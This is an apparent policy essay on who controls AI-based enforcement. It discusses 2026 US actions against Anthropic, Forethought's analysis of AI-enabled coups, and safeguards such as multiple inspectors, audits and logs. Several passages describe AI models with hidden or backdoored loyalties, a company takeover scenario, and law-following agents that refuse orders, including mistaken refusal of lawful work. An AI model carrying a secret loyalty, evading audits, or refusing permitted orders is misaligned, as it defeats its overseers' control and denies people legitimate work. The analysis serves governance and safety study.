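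Scher and Thiergart observe that verification becomes easier if fewer countries have AI chips, because fewer governments have to cooperate. For the same reason, the countries left without chips would lose some bargaining power. Before an agreement takes effect, they could use their bargaining power to set a condition for cooperating as hosts or buyers: that they receive every verdict and every report of a false alarm at the same time as the two leading powers.

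## When one government or supplier controls the enforcers

A treaty can spread control of enforcement among several states, but inside one country a single government may hold most of it. In March 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic from military work, and in June it forced the company to withdraw two models. Officials acted by letter and order, without any automated system. The disputes still show that a government can stop an AI supplier quickly, while courts can take a long time to decide whether it was allowed to.

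### The June withdrawal order

On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order providing for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. The legal site Just Security reported that the order disclaimed any compulsory licensing, and argued that licensing would have needed a basis in an existing or new law.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the practical effect "a global kill switch".

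The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safety filters with a method that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about.

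According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that an export needs a licence because the item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had often sent private letters to chip companies about particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

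It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers but not the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the order's legal backing appears "novel and uncertain".

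On 26 June the department allowed a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department noted in its letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was due back worldwide the next day, the German broadcaster DW reported. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order but dropped its case once access returned. The government had kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, and gained some influence over later releases, without a court ruling on its powers.

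The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took a similar view in June, after OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A start-up that builds its product on one of these models can't read the framework, so it can't judge how likely the model is to become unavailable.

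### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The earlier dispute began over the Pentagon's contract terms for using Claude, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

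Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these events.

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In August the California court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. It also found that the Pentagon had skipped required safeguards. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote it. Nothing in the record showed which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.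 The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The judge doubted that he would have written this to a company he thought was a saboteur.

In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in Pentagon systems as a security risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a risk. The California judge had attributed the designation to the company's speech, but the majority attributed it to the company's refusal to accept contract terms, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk”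 Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates.

| Government action | Legal basis | Review | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | A customer sued, then dropped the case | Lifted on 30 June without a ruling |
| Exclusion from sensitive military systems, with the wider bans on agencies and contractors | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 for the exclusion | Federal district court in California | Court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August |
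| Exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld on 25 September; request for a rehearing pending on 20 November |

In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

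### What the supplier could control

The Pentagon originally claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In the California case, nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't. After handing over the finished model, the company could not see the Pentagon's questions, change the model or switch it off. Its ban on surveillance and autonomous warfare was only a contract term, which it had no technical means to enforce. The government then argued that a future version of Claude might arrive with sabotage built in.

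When an agency enforces rules with an AI model that runs on its own computers, the supplier can interfere mainly through new versions, which the agency can test before installing. If the agency uses the model over the internet, the supplier, or a government with power over the supplier, can cut off access within hours. If a European regulator had been using Fable 5 to check developers' reports in June, a decision in Washington would have stopped that work for nearly three weeks, even though the regulator had no part in the dispute.

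### Why rulers have needed people who could refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, observes that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their decisions, and any of these people might refuse an outrageous order or leak it. If AI systems did this work, one person might be able to give the same order without persuading anybody.

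The paper is mostly about coups, but it also covers milder abuses. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers fully, including by enforcing the law selectively against political opponents.

Suppose a country has 2,000 AI developers and a regulator with enough staff to investigate 40 a year. A minister who wanted to punish developers that had supported the opposition would have to get officials to drop other cases, and some might object. An AI system could investigate all 2,000. If it found minor breaches at 600 of them, the minister could tell it to fine only the 20 that had supported the opposition. Each fine would punish a real breach, so a court reviewing one case at a time might see nothing wrong.

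Human officials are an unreliable safeguard too. Australian officials kept Robodebt running for years despite legal advice that it might be unlawful. After Trump's order in February, one State Department instruction was "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and several other agencies blocked Claude within days. But people who carry out a bad order can at least describe it to a court later, as Stephen Geskey did in Michigan. An AI system's records can provide similar evidence only if somebody keeps them and lets investigators read them.

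### Three ways to lose the check

Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI. Its examples are mainly armies, governments and AI companies. Applying these risk factors to a system that polices AI developers extends its argument.

Open loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. A head of state has real authority over the armed forces and may insist that military AI obey orders. Designers in a hurry might train the AI to follow both the law and the leader without deciding which comes first. The same could happen at an AI regulator whose software follows both the statute and the agency head. The head might tell it to treat one company's late form as urgent and another's as trivial. Neither instruction is obviously illegal, so the system would probably comply.

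An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks a senior executive at an AI company is the most likely person to create one. The executive could order obedient AI researchers to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then pass it on to their successors. An AI inspector based on such a model might approve its maker's reports a little too easily, or keep finding reasons to delay a rival's product.

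Ordinary testing would probably miss such a loyalty. If it affected one case in a million, 10,000 random tests would have about a 1% chance of including an affected case. A backdoor loyalty triggered by a secret phrase would be even harder to find.

Exclusive access means that a few people keep the most powerful AI for themselves, though they may have a respectable reason, such as keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists. An AI regulator could gain this kind of access through its normal work, because it would examine every developer's unreleased models and learn their security flaws. It might also decide who else could use them. The Commerce Department did this in June when it listed the organisations that could use Mythos 5, a model reportedly able to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Mayer Brown quotes Anthropic as saying that these organisations operate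 and defend critical infrastructure, which is a sensible basis for choosing them. A less scrupulous government could use the same power to reward its supporters.

These dangers can reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access to the best model could use it to hide a loyalty that an auditor with a weaker model could not find.

### How advanced the AI would have to be

Forethought acknowledges that all three risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than the models of April 2025, namely AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Either kind of loyalty would matter only if governments or armies also used such AI widely.

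The Hugging Face breach suggests that AI has advanced furthest in hacking. But no army has replaced its soldiers with AI, so the most dramatic scenarios would still require large advances in robotics and a decision to use them.

Selective enforcement requires much less advanced AI than a coup would. Robodebt used no machine learning, yet a minister in charge of it used benefit recipients' personal information to discourage criticism. In the example of the 2,000 developers, the minister would need only a system that can read filings and find minor breaches. Existing language models can do at least part of that work, so safeguards against political abuse are needed before AI could help someone stage a coup.

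### Whether courts, agencies and rivals still restrain the controller

Courts still matter. A California court issued a preliminary order blocking the wider bans within weeks of Anthropic's lawsuit. But in the other case, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing military supplies during a conflict. More than eight months after Hegseth signed the designation, Anthropic was still waiting to hear whether the full court would review it.

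The June order ended before a court could rule. A company can usually survive three weeks without its newest model, although a small company with only one product might not. An automated sanction could do its harm just as quickly, which is a good reason to let software impose only sanctions that a court can easily undo.

Other agencies restrained the White House less than one might expect, since many obeyed Trump's order immediately. But NASA and the National Security Agency were using Anthropic's Mythos model by the spring, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The model was useful for their work. Agencies would find it harder to act independently if they all depended on one AI system under the president's control.

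Anthropic's rivals were also divided. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and several technology trade associations also filed in support. Companies may defend a competitor if they fear similar treatment, but they also stand to gain the customers it loses.

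The government also had a commercial reason to settle the June dispute. Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. That concern gives some protection to a developer with customers around the world, but it would do little for a start-up whose disappearance few people would notice.

### How weak enforcement can also concentrate power

Keeping the enforcer weak is also risky, because a developer that can break the rules freely may become the one that nobody can restrain.

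Suppose two companies have equally good models, and a limit on compute lets both improve their models by only 5% a month. One secretly breaks the limit and improves its models by 10% a month. On this simple measure, its models would be about 1.3 times as capable as its rival's after six months and three times as capable after two years. The gap might grow faster if better models also sped up the company's research.

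In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research, replaces its employees, and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government finally tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots build an army of drones and takes over. The scenario is speculative, but it shows why a regulator has to act before the developer can resist.

A government could reduce the danger from competing companies by moving all frontier development into one national project. This might slow the race and protect the models better from theft. But officials outside the project might then have no comparable AI to check it with, and every agency would depend on the same supplier. Forethought therefore advises against a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

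So a country needs an enforcer strong enough to detect a secret training run, and it needs to divide control over the enforcer's sanctions among several people or bodies, much as flexHEG would divide control of chips among states.

### Using several suppliers

Forethought thinks militaries should get their AI from several independent projects, so that no one can control the whole force through a secret loyalty built into one company's AI. A regulator could do the same with its AI inspectors. How much this helps depends on how many inspectors must agree before the regulator acts.

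Suppose each inspector has a 5% chance of hiding a loyalty, independently of the others. In the worst case, all the disloyal inspectors serve the same person.

| Arrangement | Chance that they could get an innocent developer punished | Chance that they could protect a guilty developer |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 5% | 5% |
| Two inspectors, and both must report a breach | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two inspectors, and either can report a breach | 9.75% | 0.25% |
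| Three inspectors, and at least two must report a breach | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Adding a second inspector makes one kind of abuse harder and the other easier. A third helps with both, but the regulator then has to pay for three systems, show companies' secrets to all of them, and have people examine the cases where the systems disagree. The advantage shrinks if the suppliers are not really independent. They might build on the same company's model and share its weaknesses, or one government might be able to pressure them all.

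Using several suppliers can also make it easier for a government to escape the limits that one supplier sets on the use of its AI. Forethought recommends writing such limits into government contracts, partly because a government cannot change those terms on its own. In the Pentagon dispute, Hegseth could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but he could still punish the company and buy from someone else. He told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If a legislature required the same basic limits in every supplier's contract, switching suppliers would not remove them. But the legislature would have to agree on the limits first, and they would then be harder to update.

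### Looking for hidden loyalties

Forethought wants independent auditors to examine how the developer made the model, because ordinary tests can miss a secret loyalty. The auditors would need access to the model's internal workings, the training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. The developer would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that anyone could check whether the weights had since changed.

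Such an audit would expose the developer's most valuable secrets to outsiders, and few auditors could do it well. Forethought suggests that if companies refuse full access, internal teams do the deeper checks while outsiders get less access. That would be weak protection against a chief executive, who can usually replace the internal team.

Giving separate human teams control of different stages of development, and having several people review the code, would also help. In 2025, training a model to deceive took a lot of technical work, so an executive could hardly have done it without somebody noticing. If AI takes over that work, an executive may be able to do it undetected because no other people are involved. Keeping people involved will slow development, and companies in a close race will be tempted to remove them.

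### Opening the records to legislators and outsiders

Legislators could watch how the executive uses its AI. Forethought recommends sharing information about capabilities and safeguards with representatives of all the major parties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that one AI system could eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies, which may call for a stronger check by Congress. Under the US Constitution, the Senate must confirm the executive's most senior officers. Requiring similar consent for a major AI system would let senators ask who could give it orders, but if a system needed to be replaced urgently, the process could delay its replacement for months.

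Merely notifying legislators achieves less. The Pentagon had to explain its designation of Anthropic to congressional committees. Hegseth's letters did not describe any milder measures he had considered, and Congress did not ask for more information. Legislators need technical staff, and opposition members need the power to demand answers, because the president's party could decline to ask difficult questions.

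Logs would let outsiders check those answers. An AI regulator's logs should record who gave each instruction, which cases the system opened and which it dropped. In the example of the 20 fined developers, someone who saw only those 20 files would find a real breach in each, but the log of all 600 would show that the regulator had left the other 580 alone.

To protect companies' secrets and avoid helping people evade the rules, a regulator could publish only totals from its enforcement log and give auditors, courts and legislators access to the details. It should also keep a copy of the log where the agency head can't delete it, because otherwise the head could order an abuse and then erase the record.

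### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe proposed the automatability trigger with Kevin Frazier. He and other co-authors have also argued for law-following AI, meaning agents designed to refuse orders to break the law, even from the person or organisation they work for. Such agents would restore some of the protection that human officials provide. For instance, an AI regulator might refuse to invent a breach or erase evidence, no matter who asked.

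A law-following agent might have refused to average people's income under Robodebt if it had read the lawyers' advice from 2014. If it had seen only the cabinet proposal, which stated that no new law was necessary, it would have had much less reason to object. Such an agent therefore needs access to legal advice that its superiors may prefer to withhold.

It would also struggle where the law is unclear. Suppose a federal agency had told an AI agent in February 2026 to remove Anthropic's products. In August the California judge found such orders by eight civilian agencies unlawful. A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a separate law. Even a very capable agent could not have been sure how the courts would rule. Agents could reasonably refuse plainly illegal orders and send doubtful ones to a lawyer outside the agency, although the lawyer's answer could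 come too late in an emergency.

Some dangerous orders are legal. Anthropic refused to allow "all lawful uses" partly because it thought existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with surveillance. A law-following agent would permit any surveillance the law still allowed. An agent that handles only one of the 20 fines may also fail to recognise selective enforcement, because that fine is a lawful penalty for a genuine breach. Forethought therefore recommends reviewing logs across many sessions as well as training models to refuse.

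AI agents will sometimes refuse lawful orders by mistake. If a regulator's agents handled a million instructions a year and wrongly refused one in 1,000, they would block 1,000 lawful instructions. Someone has to be able to overrule them, but an agency head who could do that alone could also overrule correct refusals. The regulator could require a judge or an official from another body to approve each override. Reviewing 1,000 mistaken refusals at 30 minutes each would take 500 hours a year, and urgent cases would need someone on call at night.
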